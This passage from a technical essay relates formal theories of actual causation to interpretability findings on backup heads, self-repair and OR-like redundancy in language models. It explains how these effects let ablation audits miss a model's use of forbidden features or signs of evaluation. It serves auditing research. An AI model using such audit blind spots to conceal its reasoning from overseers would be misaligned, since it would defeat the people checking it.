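- **(b)** Returning X to x while keeping W at w brings φ back, and φ still holds if we also set any of the other variables in Z to the values they actually had. In symbols, [X ← x, W ← w, Z′ ← z] φ for every subset Z′ of Z, where z stands for the actual values.

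Part (a) lets us suppose that Billy never threw, and then the shattering depends on Suzy's throw. Part (a) alone would make Billy's throw a cause too, since we could also suppose that Suzy never threw. Part (b) rules his throw out because his rock did not actually hit the bottle, and if we hold that fact fixed while supposing that Suzy didn't throw, his throw no longer shatters the bottle.

The 2005 update requires part (b) to hold even if we set only some of the W variables to w. Without this requirement, a person who loads a gun that nobody fires can count as a cause of a death from someone else's shot.

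Halpern's modified version replaces all of this with a single requirement. There must be a set W of variables and a value x′ such that changing X to x′ while holding W fixed at its *actual* values w\* prevents φ: [X ← x′, W ← w\*] ¬φ. Part (b) then follows.

The *witness*, the evidence that AC2 holds, consists of the variables held fixed, the values they are held at, and the alternative value x′. When the outcome depends on X in the ordinary way, no variables need to be held fixed, so dependence on a single factor is enough for causation under all three versions.

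### Verdicts on the four programs

Take the man with a high income again, with A = 1 and Q = 1.

In the parallel program, A is a cause under the original definition. The witness sets Q to 0, and Y then follows A. The modified definition doesn't allow this because Q was actually 1. While Q stays at 1, the program approves him whatever A is. Only changing A and Q together prevents the approval, so the pair is the cause and A is part of it.

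In the forbidden-first program, K was actually 0. If we hold K at 0 and change A to 0, P drops to 0, the backup can't respond, and the program refuses him. A is therefore a cause by itself under all three versions. Income is not, because P is 1 whatever his income is, and that is enough for approval.

The permitted-first program gives the reverse result. P = 1 because of his income, and flipping A changes neither P nor Y, whichever variables we hold at their actual values. The original definition also lets us suppose that his income was low, but part (b) then fails when we hold K at its actual value of 0. So A is not a cause, and it isn't part of a joint cause either, since income is a cause by itself.

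For the religious candidate in the cancelling program, A = 1, B = 1, C = 0 and Y = 0. If we hold C at 0, so that Cindy doesn't object, and flip A to 0, Billy no longer objects either and the candidate gets the job. Religion is therefore a cause of the rejection, even though the output never depends on it. The same argument applies to a non-religious candidate, with B held fixed instead of C.

| Is A = 1 a cause of the output? | Lewis's chains | NESS, judged from inputs and outputs | Original Halpern-Pearl | Modified Halpern-Pearl |
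|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | No | Yes | Yes | Part of a joint cause |
| Forbidden-first | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Permitted-first | No | Yes | No | No |
| Cancelling | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

In the cancelling program, A is a cause of the rejection on Lewis's account because a chain of dependence links them. B depends on A, and the rejection depends on B, because if we overwrite B with 0 and leave A at 1, neither Billy nor Cindy objects.

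The modified definition can also be used as a test. A tester records the model's internal values on the real input, freezes some of them, changes the forbidden feature and checks whether the output changes. This requires access to the model's internals and a good idea of which values to freeze. In a language model, those might be the outputs of an attention head that acts as a backup.

### The choice of variables

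These verdicts depend on which variables the description includes. In an example Halpern takes from Hall, an engineer flips a switch and sends a train down the right track instead of the left. The tracks rejoin further on, so the train arrives either way. Flipping the switch is not a cause of the arrival if a single variable records which track the train took, but it is a cause if "took the left track" and "took the right track" are separate variables. The witness holds "took the left track" at 0 and leaves the switch unflipped, so the train takes neither track and never arrives.

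The two-variable version is the cancelling program with different names. Billy's objection corresponds to the right-hand track, Cindy's to the left-hand track, and the rejection to the arrival. If we rewrote the program with a single variable recording which of them objects, religion would no longer be a cause of the rejection.

Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock handle the train example by adding a condition of *normality*, which excludes witnesses that are less normal than what actually happened. A train that avoids the left track when the switch points left is abnormal, so the engineer no longer counts as a cause. But the same condition could clear the cancelling program, because its witness requires Cindy to accept a non-religious candidate against her own rule, and that would conflict with Beckers's judgement that the rejection is unfair. This disagreement depends on whether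 different routes to the same outcome matter, which the equations can't settle. For a rule against considering religion, there is a good case that they do matter, since both routes consist of someone objecting to the candidate's religion or lack of it.

Which variables count as causes in the parallel program also depends on how we describe it. If we add a variable K = (Q and not A) and compute Y as "A or K", the decisions stay the same, but A is now a cause by itself and Q isn't part of any cause. Halpern regards this as a feature of his definition, because including such a variable signals that we care how the outcome came about. An auditor of ordinary software has less freedom to choose variables than a philosopher inventing an example, since the code fixes which intermediate values exist. In a neural network, training fixes the numbers, but the auditor still chooses whether to treat neurons,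 attention heads or directions as the variables.

### Disagreements between definitions

*On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) gives a case on which the definitions disagree. Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison, and Julie gives him a full one. Jane is a cause of his death under the original definition, but not under the NESS test or the modified definition, because Julie's dose was enough without hers. But if Julie's only alternative was to give half a dose, Jane is a cause under the modified definition too. Dyrkolbotn sees no reason why Jane's status should depend on Julie's options, and prefers to treat anything that contributed as a cause.

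This case can also arise in a credit score that adds up points. Suppose approval takes 100 points, a high income is worth 100 and being male is worth 50. For a man with a high income, sex is not a cause under the modified definition if a lower income could have scored 0. If the lowest income band scores 50 instead, sex becomes part of a joint cause, although nothing about this applicant or his score has changed.

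Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, objects to how researchers adjust these definitions to fit each new counterexample, because there are too many examples, and even more intuitions about them, for this to produce agreement. He starts from the NESS idea instead and makes it precise with structural equations. He combines six notions of sufficiency with two of necessity to get twelve definitions, then proves that one of them is equivalent to Halpern's modified definition and none to the original or updated version.

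Roughly, his preferred definition sets two conditions for X = x to be a cause. First, X = x, together with some other facts that actually held, must guarantee the outcome through a chain or network of variables, whatever values the variables outside it take. Second, some alternative value of X, with the same facts, must not guarantee the outcome through that network or any part of it. This definition agrees with the modified definition on the four programs, except that it counts A as a full cause in the parallel one. In the forbidden-first program, for example, A = 1 guarantees P = 1, which guarantees approval whatever the value of K, while A = 0 does not guarantee approval through P.

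One of his reasons is consistency. He examines six variations on a single equation, which can be restated for the lender. Suppose the program approves an applicant if he is a man and a "sex rule" is switched on (S = 1), or if a separate rule R applies. A man applies, and R = 1. Under Beckers's definition, his sex is a cause of the approval exactly when S = 1. The modified definition gives less orderly results:

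- If the program switches the sex rule on only when R applies, so that S = R, his sex is not a cause, even though the sex rule is on and he satisfies it.
- If R is a fallback that applies only when the sex rule is off, so that R = (not S), his sex is part of a joint cause, even though the sex rule is off. Changing his sex and switching the rule on together would have led to a refusal, and neither change alone would.

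Anyone enforcing a ban on using sex would probably want the opposite answer in both cases.

Beckers also cites an example from Rosenberg and Glymour, in which a gang leader orders his obedient followers to join him in shooting someone. They all fire at once, and any one shot would have been fatal. Under the modified definition, only the leader is a cause of the death, because the death depends on his decision alone. A component that merely copies another's value would likewise not count as a cause.

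Under Beckers's own definition, X can be a cause even when no intervention on the other variables would make the outcome depend on X. An auditor searching for Halpern's kind of witness could therefore miss it. Beckers gives an example in which he finds it plausible either to call X a cause or not to. The wider debate is also unresolved. In *Metaphysics of Causation*, Kistler (2025) reviews six families of theories and concludes that none explains causation entirely in other terms.

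### Degrees of responsibility

So far, each factor has either been a cause or not. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) introduced a measure of how much each cause matters, called its *degree of responsibility*. This is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of changes to the rest of the situation that would make the outcome depend on the factor. A factor that is not a cause gets 0.

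Suppose a candidate wins an election 11–0. Five voters would have to switch, making the result 6–5, before any one of the remaining votes was decisive. So k = 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 win, every vote for the winner is already decisive, so each of those voters has a degree of 1. A larger margin makes the degree smaller but never zero. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) also gives the example of a 1001–0 win, where each voter's degree is 1/501.

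These degrees are not shares of a fixed total (in the 11–0 election they add up to 11/6), so they avoid the cancellation that produced false zeros for Shapley values. In the "exclusive or" example, the man's refusal depends on his sex, so sex has a degree of responsibility of 1 but a Shapley value of 0 with the all-zero baseline.

In the parallel program, one change (lowering the man's income) makes his sex decisive, so its degree of responsibility is 1/2. In the forbidden-first program, the degree depends on whether we may hold K at its actual value of 0. If we may, no changes are needed and the degree is 1. But that test combines P = 0, Q = 1 and K = 0, which the program never produces by itself. If we rule that combination out, we have to lower his income instead, and the degree falls to 1/2. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* notes that Suzy's degree in the rock-throwing story also depends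 on which settings the model allows.

Chockler and Halpern define *degree of blame* as the expected degree of responsibility, given what someone knows. Chockler (2016) illustrates it in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* with a firing squad of ten in which only one marksman has a live bullet and nobody knows which one. That marksman's degree of responsibility is 1 and everyone else's is 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. An auditor who can see only the decisions is in a similar position. If the forbidden-first and permitted-first programs seem equally likely, and sex has a degree of responsibility of 1 in the first and 0 in the second, its expected degree of responsibility is 1/2, and observing more decisions will not change that.

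### The difficulty of ruling out a cause

Even with full access to the equations, deciding whether something is an actual cause can be hard. Halpern proves that the problem is NP-complete for a single variable under the modified definition. Checking a supplied witness takes one run of the program, but no known method always finds a witness quickly. For causes that may consist of several variables, the problem is D<sub>1</sub><sup>P</sup>-complete, because AC3 also requires showing that no smaller selection is enough. The problem is harder under the earlier definitions, Σ<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup>-complete for the original and D<sub>2</sub><sup>P</sup>-complete for the updated one. Under these two, even checking a proposed witness can take a long time, since part (b) covers every subset of the other variables.

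These are worst-case results, but they point to a difficulty for certificates. An auditor needs only one witness to show that a feature contributed to a decision, but must exclude every possible witness to show that it did not. The permitted-first program has only eight ways to choose which of Q, P and K to hold fixed, while a program with 100 internal components has 2<sup>100</sup>, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. An auditor who understands how a program works can sometimes replace the search with a short argument. In the permitted-first program, for example, P is 1 whatever A is, and P = 1 guarantees approval, so no witness can exist.

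Each of these theories recognises some causes that the outcome did not need. If changing a single feature would have changed the decision, that feature is a cause under all three Halpern-Pearl definitions, and under those of Lewis and Beckers. An ablation that changes the output is therefore good evidence that the feature contributed. If the output stays the same, the ablation shows that the decision did not need the feature, but the feature may still have produced it.

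## Do language models contain this kind of redundancy?

Researchers have found backups in real language models, but those backups rarely work as cleanly as the ones in the four small programs. The best-studied example is in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how it continues prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. A simple way to find it is to list the names, discard any that occur twice and output the one that remains.

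Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to a *circuit*, a subset of the model's components that accounts for most of its performance on a task. It contains 26 heads. Some detect the repeated name, others steer later heads away from it, and three *name movers* copy the remaining name to the output. Two *negative name movers* make the right name less likely. When Wang and colleagues ablated the name movers, several *backup name movers*, heads that do not normally copy the name, began to copy it.

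They measured performance in *logits*, the scores that a model gives to possible next words before converting those scores into probabilities. The margin is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) remeasured the circuit in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. On their prompts the margin was 2.57, which makes "Mary" about 13 times as likely as "John". Removing all three name movers lowered it by only 0.28, to 2.29, which still makes "Mary" about 10 times as likely. Meanwhile, the contribution of the eight known backups to the margin rose from 0.57 to 1.68. An auditor who removed only the name movers could easily miss this and conclude that they hardly mattered. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual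 effects.

Gong and colleagues also ran a test much like the one Halpern's modified definition requires. They removed the name movers and froze the backups at their outputs from the normal run. The margin fell by a further 0.57, so the backups' response had hidden part of the damage. The average margin still favoured the right name by about 1.7. Freezing these eight heads therefore shows that the name movers contributed to the margin, but not that the model would have chosen the wrong name without them.

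They also prove that an auditor who only measures components one at a time in the intact model cannot always tell a completely dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Finding such backups takes other methods, such as removing several components together.

### Direct and total effects

These results arise from a difference between two measures of a component's effect. Let Y be the output, Z the component, z′ its replacement value, and M all the other components, whose normal values are m.

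- The *total effect* of the replacement is Y(Z ← z′) − Y. Later components recompute their values as usual, so this is what an ordinary ablation measures.
- The *direct effect* is Y(Z ← z′, M ← m) − Y. Everything else stays at its normal value.

In the forbidden-first program, overwriting P with 0 for the man with a high income has a total effect of 0, because K switches on. The direct effect, with K held at its normal value of 0, is −1.

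Direct effects are easy to estimate in a language model. Each component adds its output to a running total, the *residual stream*, which the model converts into logits at the end. A head's direct effect on a word is roughly how much its own output adds to that word's logit.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, compared the two measures in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated each layer by replacing its output with its output on other prompts. They expected the effect of an ablation to be at least as large as the layer's direct contribution, since it might also disrupt later layers. The effect was usually smaller. In their examples, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 made those in layer 20 contribute more. They named this the *Hydra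 effect*, after the mythical monster that regrows its severed heads.

A second response came from the later *feed-forward layers*, the blocks of neurons that alternate with the attention layers. These normally lower the logit of the model's top-ranked word, but they lowered it less after the ablation. At the middle layers, where the effects were strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

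McGrath and colleagues illustrate the responses with a toy model, y = x + f, in which x is the component under test and u is its normal value. With *erasure*, f = −x, so y is always 0. With *self-repair*, f is 0 when x = u and becomes u when someone sets x to 0, so y is always u. Ablating x doesn't change y in either case, although x never had any net influence under erasure and supplied the whole output under self-repair until the ablation.

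A direct effect of zero doesn't certify that a component went unused either. The early layers of the Chinchilla model had almost no direct effect on the answer, but ablating them did a lot of damage because later layers depended on their outputs.

### How self-repair works

McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers and used one kind of prompt. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads from models in several families and ran the models on ordinary text from their training data. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct word's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired 0.3.

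Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many of the later layers, but it was partial and noisy. The amount varied greatly from word to word, even for the same head, and on some words the model did better with the head removed. They take some comfort in repair usually being incomplete, because an important component will still tend to stand out. This is more useful to a researcher looking for the main parts of a circuit than to an auditor, who wants to conclude that the components that do not stand out are unimportant.

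Some of the repair comes from simple arithmetic. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size, S. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, S′, and everything that remains counts for more. If ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect, and no other component responds, the logit changes by

(S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · ΔDE.

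Suppose the right word has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, even though no backup exists. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat the figure as a rough guide. The offset also depends on what value replaces the head's output. Setting the output to zero can change S a lot. For one head in the last layer of a small model, this sometimes raised the right word's logit even though the head had been adding to it.

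Another part comes from what Rushing and Nanda call *anti-erasure*. Suppose a head adds 1 to a word's logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often account for much of this effect. When they ablated one head in Llama-7B, a single neuron among the 11,008 in the last feed-forward layer made up for at least a tenth of the head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. But the neurons responsible change from prompt to prompt, so an auditor can't identify them once and freeze them in every later test.

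Attention heads can do something similar. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) examined one of GPT-2 small's two negative name movers on ordinary text. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love" because the word has already appeared. In response, the head attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. This *copy suppression* accounts for about 77% of what the head does. In the indirect-object task, the name movers predict "Mary" and the negative heads suppress that prediction. When the name movers are removed, the negative heads have less to suppress, so the margin partly recovers. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair in this task to the two negative heads.

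The backup name movers attend less to a name while the name movers are copying it, and more once the name movers are removed.

*Self-repair* may therefore be a misleading name for some of these effects. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the opposition already exists in the intact model and that an ablation only exposes it. In the indirect-object task, it finds seven heads that fit its proposed law for how heads respond to an ablation, and all seven are counterweights. This account describes copy suppression and anti-erasure well, but it fits the backup name movers less well, because McDougall and colleagues found that those heads have no large negative effect in the normal run and start to help only after the ablation.

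### Larger and newer models

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) separates these mechanisms in GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, and in Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. It ablates *retrieval heads*, which fetch information from earlier in the text. When ten were removed from GPT-2 XL, the rest of the model repaired 0.97 logits, 0.51 of which came from other components increasing their support. When twenty or more were removed, this backup response was at least twice as large as the effect of weaker copy suppression.

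The same work found repair in a smaller Pythia model after rounding the heads' weights to 4-bit numbers, a common way to reduce the computing resources needed to run models. The rounding was deliberately crude, but it left the heads active, so repair doesn't happen only when components are deleted.

In many newer models, layers also correct one another during normal operation. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer wrote. The outputs of neighbouring layers had an average similarity of about −0.2, on a scale from −1 (exactly opposite) to 1 (the same direction). This pattern was absent at the start of training and developed during it.

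To test whether one layer was responding to the other, Patrawala and colleagues scaled a layer's contribution before the next layer received it. Doubling the contribution strengthened the next layer's opposition to it. Removing it sometimes led the next layer to write in the same direction as the missing contribution, most strongly in the earlier layers. So an auditor who ablates a layer in one of these models also removes the correction it would have triggered, and may cause the next layer to replace the missing contribution. GPT-2 lacks this mechanism, so the many experiments on GPT-2 small can't show how much it matters.

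None of these experiments covers a current frontier model.

### How common are OR-like connections?

In the parallel program, A and Q are active together and either is enough. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for connections of this kind in GPT-2 small. They call a group of connections into a component an OR gate if any one connection is enough to activate the component, an AND gate if all of them are needed, and an ADDER gate if each adds its own share.

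They tell these apart by intervening in two directions. *Noising* starts from a normal prompt and replaces one connection's value with its value on an altered prompt. *Denoising* starts from the altered prompt and restores one normal value. In the parallel program, noising A at (1,1) changes nothing, because Q is still 1. Denoising A at (0,0) turns a refusal into an approval. Chen and colleagues therefore classify a connection as OR if denoising it affects the output but noising it does not. As a check, they removed connections from the OR groups and found that removing one had little effect on the output.

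The number of OR connections Chen and colleagues found depended on the search method. ACDC, a method that tests connections one after another and discards those that seem unimportant, returned nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER connections. Two other methods returned far fewer OR connections. ACDC's nearly equal split may partly reflect the set-up, because they tuned the noising and denoising searches to return similar numbers of connections, which makes the AND and OR counts more similar. So there is no reliable estimate of how common OR connections are in GPT-2 small, let alone in other models.

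Their other findings are more useful to an auditor. In the indirect-object circuit, the OR connections into a component almost always came from heads with the same function. Most methods for finding circuits rely on noising and miss some or all of the connections in an OR gate. Those that also estimate each connection's effect from gradients miss them all. Noising does find ADDER connections, which contributed most to the output.

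### Why would a model repair itself?

Nobody ablates a model's heads in normal use, so it is not obvious why training would produce backups. Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was *dropout*, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training so that it learns not to rely on any one part. But the Chinchilla model also compensated for ablated components, and its developers had not used dropout. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training without dropout can have a similar effect if updates to the model occasionally break components, which would favor networks that still work when a component fails.

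Rushing and Nanda discuss a more general idea, the *iterative inference* hypothesis. On this view, the residual stream holds a draft of the answer, which each layer refines. Several heads can do the same job, and the first one to do it also leaves a signal that the job is done. Ablating that head removes the signal, so a later head does the job instead. In support, they report that the backup name movers begin copying names when they receive the input that the name movers normally get. Some heads also contribute less when their own output is fed back into their input. But the heads that continue repeated sequences do not seem to have backups, so the hypothesis can't describe every part of a model.

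Other forms of self-repair don't need such an explanation. Rescaling follows from the arithmetic of normalisation, and copy suppression may exist because it improves predictions. McDougall and colleagues found that removing the direct effect of the head they studied changed GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to underconfident, though they consider their theories of why such heads form speculative.

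What a null result means depends on which explanation is right. If the repair comes from normalisation, the model may have no second way to compute the answer, and a different replacement value may reveal the component's effect. If iterative inference is right, the model has a second way to compute the answer and may use it on other inputs even when nothing is ablated. Rushing and Nanda note that the backup name movers copy names in some ordinary text.

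### Overdetermination, preemption or neither

The mechanisms correspond to different cases from the philosophy of causation.

| Mechanism | Normal run | After ablation | Closest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR-like connections | Several inputs are active | The remaining inputs are enough | Overdetermination |
| Backup heads | They contribute a little | They contribute more | Mostly preemption |
| Copy suppression and anti-erasure | They oppose the main component | They oppose it less | Neither: partial cancellation |
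| Normalisation | It scales the whole stream | It magnifies what is left | Neither |

We can't tell whether the name movers and their backups are a case of overdetermination or preemption just from the finding that joint removal does 1.9 times the summed damage. In both the parallel and the forbidden-first program, removing either path alone does nothing and removing both stops the approval. Overdetermination and preemption differ in how active the backup was before the ablation. The backups in Gong and colleagues' study were already supplying about a third of the support they supplied afterwards (0.57 out of 1.68), so the case is mostly preemption with some overdetermination.

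Copy suppression looks more like the cancelling program. The two effects cancel exactly in that program, but in the language models some of the component's effect usually remains.

When repair is partial, the logits still depend on the ablated component in the but-for sense. But many audits look only at a decision, which can hide a partial effect. If a lender approved every applicant with a margin above 2, a drop from 2.57 to 2.29 would not change the decision, but the same 0.28 drop would mean a refusal for an applicant who started at 2.1. An auditor can avoid some false reassurance by recording the underlying scores as well as the decisions.

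### From permitted tasks to forbidden features

These experiments concern names, facts and ordinary next-word prediction, where the model is supposed to use the information. None tested whether a model has backups for race, sex or signs that it is being evaluated. Normalisation works the same way whatever a component represents, so some repair is likely for those features too. Dedicated backups are harder to predict, since they seem to exist for some tasks and not others. When Anthropic suppressed directions related to fake or suspicious content in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's behaviour changed, so any repair in that case was incomplete.

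The name movers and their backups are separate components, but they get their information from the same names in the prompt. A program with this structure would be P = A, K = (A and not P), Y = P or K. If A is 1 and we overwrite P with 0, K becomes 1 and the output stays at 1. If we change A to 0, P and K are both 0 and the output changes. Similarly, if a lender's model had three heads that detected the applicant's sex and eight more in reserve, ablating the three might not change the output, but flipping the sex on the application would affect all eleven. This kind of self-repair undermines certificates based on ablating components, but not direct tests of the input, which fail only when the second route uses a different feature, as in the forbidden-first program.

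Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, found that language models often still answered correctly after words in their prompts were deleted, replaced or scrambled, though less often as the damage increased. They tested five models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters, and left intact the answer choices and, in reading passages, the words that gave the answer. Small models that they trained only on clean number sequences could also recover from corrupted ones, and removing up to all eight heads in a single layer barely changed these models' average accuracy on corrupted sequences. Deleting a phrase that reveals that a prompt is a test may therefore leave a model's answer unchanged because the rest of the prompt is enough, but Garg and Beck did not test such phrases.

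## Can removing several components together uncover hidden use?

Removing several components together uncovers some use that single ablations miss, but it can also flag an idle path as used and hide effects that cancel. All three results occur among the four small programs. The input is again the man with a high income (A = 1, Q = 1), except in the cancelling program, where it is the religious candidate (A = 1). Each program can be treated as two paths that meet at the output. The paths are A and Q in the parallel program, P and K in the two ordered programs, and B and C in the cancelling program. Removing a path here means replacing its value with the one it has when A and Q are both 0.

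| Does the output change? | Parallel | Forbidden-first | Permitted-first | Cancelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one path | No | No | No | Yes, for B |
| Remove both paths | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Change A, freeze the other path at its actual value | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| *Did A contribute?* | *Jointly with Q* | *Yes* | *No* | *Yes* |

Freezing, the test from Halpern's modified definition, detects A in the forbidden-first program because the frozen backup can't respond. In the parallel program, freezing detects nothing, because Q's actual value is enough for approval. Only removing both paths shows that they matter. But the same joint removal also changes the output of the permitted-first program, where the man's sex played no part.

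In the cancelling program, replacing B alone removes Billy's objection, and the candidate gets the job. Replacing B and C together removes Billy's objection but adds Cindy's, so the candidate is still rejected. The second result depends on the replacement values. If we set both B and C to 0, nobody objects and the candidate gets the job.

Unlike any single row of the table, Halpern's full definition handles all four programs, but only because it allows both kinds of intervention and then discards unnecessary factors, such as A in the permitted-first program.

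### Missed causes and broken chains

Mueller argues that researchers who test components one at a time systematically miss redundant causes. Redundancy is common in neural networks, since developers can often prune them heavily with little loss of performance. In overdetermination, two neurons can each push a third close to its maximum, so both look unimportant when ablated one at a time. Preemption, in which one component keeps a backup from acting, is easier to discover because a researcher who has found the first component can remove it and see what takes over. With overdetermination, the researcher has no first component to start from, because ablating one at a time reveals neither.

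Mueller also warns that when one thing depends on a second, and the second on a third, the first may not depend on the third. In an example from Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The ducking depended on the boulder, and the survival depended on the ducking. But the survival didn't depend on the boulder, because without it the hiker would have been in no danger. The cancelling program has the same structure. Billy's objection corresponds to the ducking, Cindy's to the absence of a boulder, and the rejection to the survival. So an auditor who finds that a component depends on sex, and that the decision depends on the component, has not yet shown that the decision depends on sex.

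Keeping only the components that change the output can also hide the inputs to a feature. In a published circuit for a small language model, Pythia 70M, a feature that continues numbered lists appeared to have no inputs. Mueller found detectors for numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences by measuring effects on that feature instead of on the model's output.

Mueller therefore recommends reading each link in a circuit as a local claim and keeping some components that affect later components but not the output. To find redundant causes, Mueller recommends injecting high values into inactive components as well as ablating active ones, and searching over sets of components where possible. Mueller also suggests developing these methods on toy models with known overdetermination and preemption.

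Accepting a few missed components keeps the search manageable, but Mueller argues that it could bias the results, because some kinds of feature may be more redundant than others. A single missed path can also make an auditor's certificate false.

Mueller concedes that causes in language models usually add up, so that each has some effect alone. He also concedes that, as of 2024, nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Some later results fit the additive picture. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied models that must choose between what an image shows and what they have learned to expect. In Qwen-VL 7B, 85.5% of the answers that flipped when a group of heads was ablated together did not flip when any single head was ablated. But ablating single heads still lowered the margin.

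Redundancy was stronger in the small sorting networks of *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026). Ablating certain components one at a time lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while ablating them together lowered it by 43.8. In one of the ten networks, the single ablations did not lower accuracy on average, but the joint ablation reduced it from 73% to zero. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also describes earlier work on Llama-2 7B in which several parallel pathways produced the same answer, each using a different part of the text.

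### Noising and denoising

Mueller's advice to inject values as well as remove them resembles a result from Chen and colleagues, who prove that denoising can miss connections in an AND gate, just as noising can miss them in an OR gate.

Suppose a lender approves only men with high incomes, so Y = A and Q, where A is 1 for men and Q is 1 for high incomes. Noising A at (1,1) turns the approval into a refusal, but denoising A at (0,0) changes nothing because Q is still 0. If the rule is "A or Q" instead, noising A changes nothing and denoising it turns the refusal into an approval. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) works through the same two cases, and notes that heads that depend on one another in series can act like an AND gate, while backup heads can act like an OR gate. When the two searches are compared, a connection found only by noising belongs to an AND gate, one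 found only by denoising belongs to an OR gate, and one found by both belongs to an ADDER gate.

Denoising also works well on the two ordered programs if the auditor applies it to internal values. The auditor starts with an applicant who has A = 0 and Q = 0, then restores the values that P and K had for the man with a high income. Restoring P = 1 produces an approval, and restoring K = 0 changes nothing. P carries sex in the forbidden-first program and income in the permitted-first one, so in each program the test identifies the path that produced the man's approval. The test fails on the cancelling program. If the auditor restores Billy's objection while processing a non-religious candidate, nothing changes, because Cindy has already objected.

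Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show how the two measurements are related:

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction.

The *interaction* is how much the component's effect depends on whether the rest of the model is processing the normal or the altered prompt. In the parallel program, A's noising effect is 0, its denoising effect is 1 and the interaction is −1. One name mover in GPT-2 small had a denoising effect of 2.58 on the margin but a noising effect of only 0.29. Heads that detect repeated names had a larger effect under noising and almost none under denoising.

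Interactions also mean that removing more components doesn't always do more damage. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that replacing the outputs of the 26 heads in the indirect-object circuit lowered the margin by 4.75, while replacing those of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other heads helped the model while the circuit was intact but pushed it towards the wrong name once the circuit was gone, so an auditor who replaced them all at once would have underestimated the circuit's effect.

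### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues developed *conditional co-ablation* to find backups without testing every combination. The auditor supplies a *primary set* S of components already known to matter, such as the three name movers. The method then tests which other components matter more once S is removed.

Let z<sub>0</sub> be the model's normal logits and z<sub>M</sub> its logits after the removal of a set M. For each candidate component u, the method measures two effects and compares their sizes:

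- the effect of removing u from the intact model, δ<sub>u</sub> = z<sub>0</sub> − z<sub>{u}</sub>
- the effect of removing u after S, δ<sub>u|S</sub> = z<sub>S</sub> − z<sub>S ∪ {u}</sub>
- the score, E(δ<sub>u|S</sub>) − E(δ<sub>u</sub>).

The size E(v) of a change v in the logits is its variance across possible next words, Σ<sub>i</sub> p<sub>i</sub>(v<sub>i</sub> − v̄)², averaged over prompts. Here p<sub>i</sub> is the probability the model normally gives word i, and v̄ is the average of v weighted by these probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit has size zero, as it should, because it leaves the probabilities unchanged.

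Gong and colleagues' proof that measurements in the intact model can miss a dormant backup uses a small constructed model. Its logits are a fixed part plus

[q + (1 − q)b] · w,

where w is some pattern of logits, q is 1 when S is present and 0 when it is gone, and b is the activation of a backup. Another component, n, appears nowhere in the formula. Both b and n are normally 1, and ablation sets them to 0.

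While S is present, the bracket equals 1 whatever b is. Removing either b or n has no effect, and the gradient is zero for both. They also have the same activation, so no score based on these measurements can tell them apart. Once S is removed, the bracket equals b, so removing b eliminates w, while removing n still has no effect. The bracket is the same formula as "A or Q", so the proof covers both a backup that is active all along but makes no difference and one that switches on later.

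Gong and colleagues also show what the change in a component's effect consists of. For two components, the interaction is their joint effect minus their separate effects: I<sub>{u,s}</sub> = δ<sub>{u,s}</sub> − δ<sub>u</sub> − δ<sub>s</sub>. (This is a different quantity from the interaction in Vaidyanathan and colleagues' equation, which compares two prompts.) In the parallel program, the two paths have an interaction of 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. For a larger set, the interaction is whatever remains of the joint effect after subtracting the interactions of all its smaller subsets. It follows that

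δ<sub>u|S</sub> − δ<sub>u</sub> = Σ<sub>R</sub> I<sub>R ∪ {u}</sub>,

where R runs over the non-empty subsets of S. With three name movers there are seven such terms for each candidate: three for pairs, three for triples and one for all four heads together. The method gets their sum without measuring any of them separately. Because it is a sum, positive and negative terms can still cancel.

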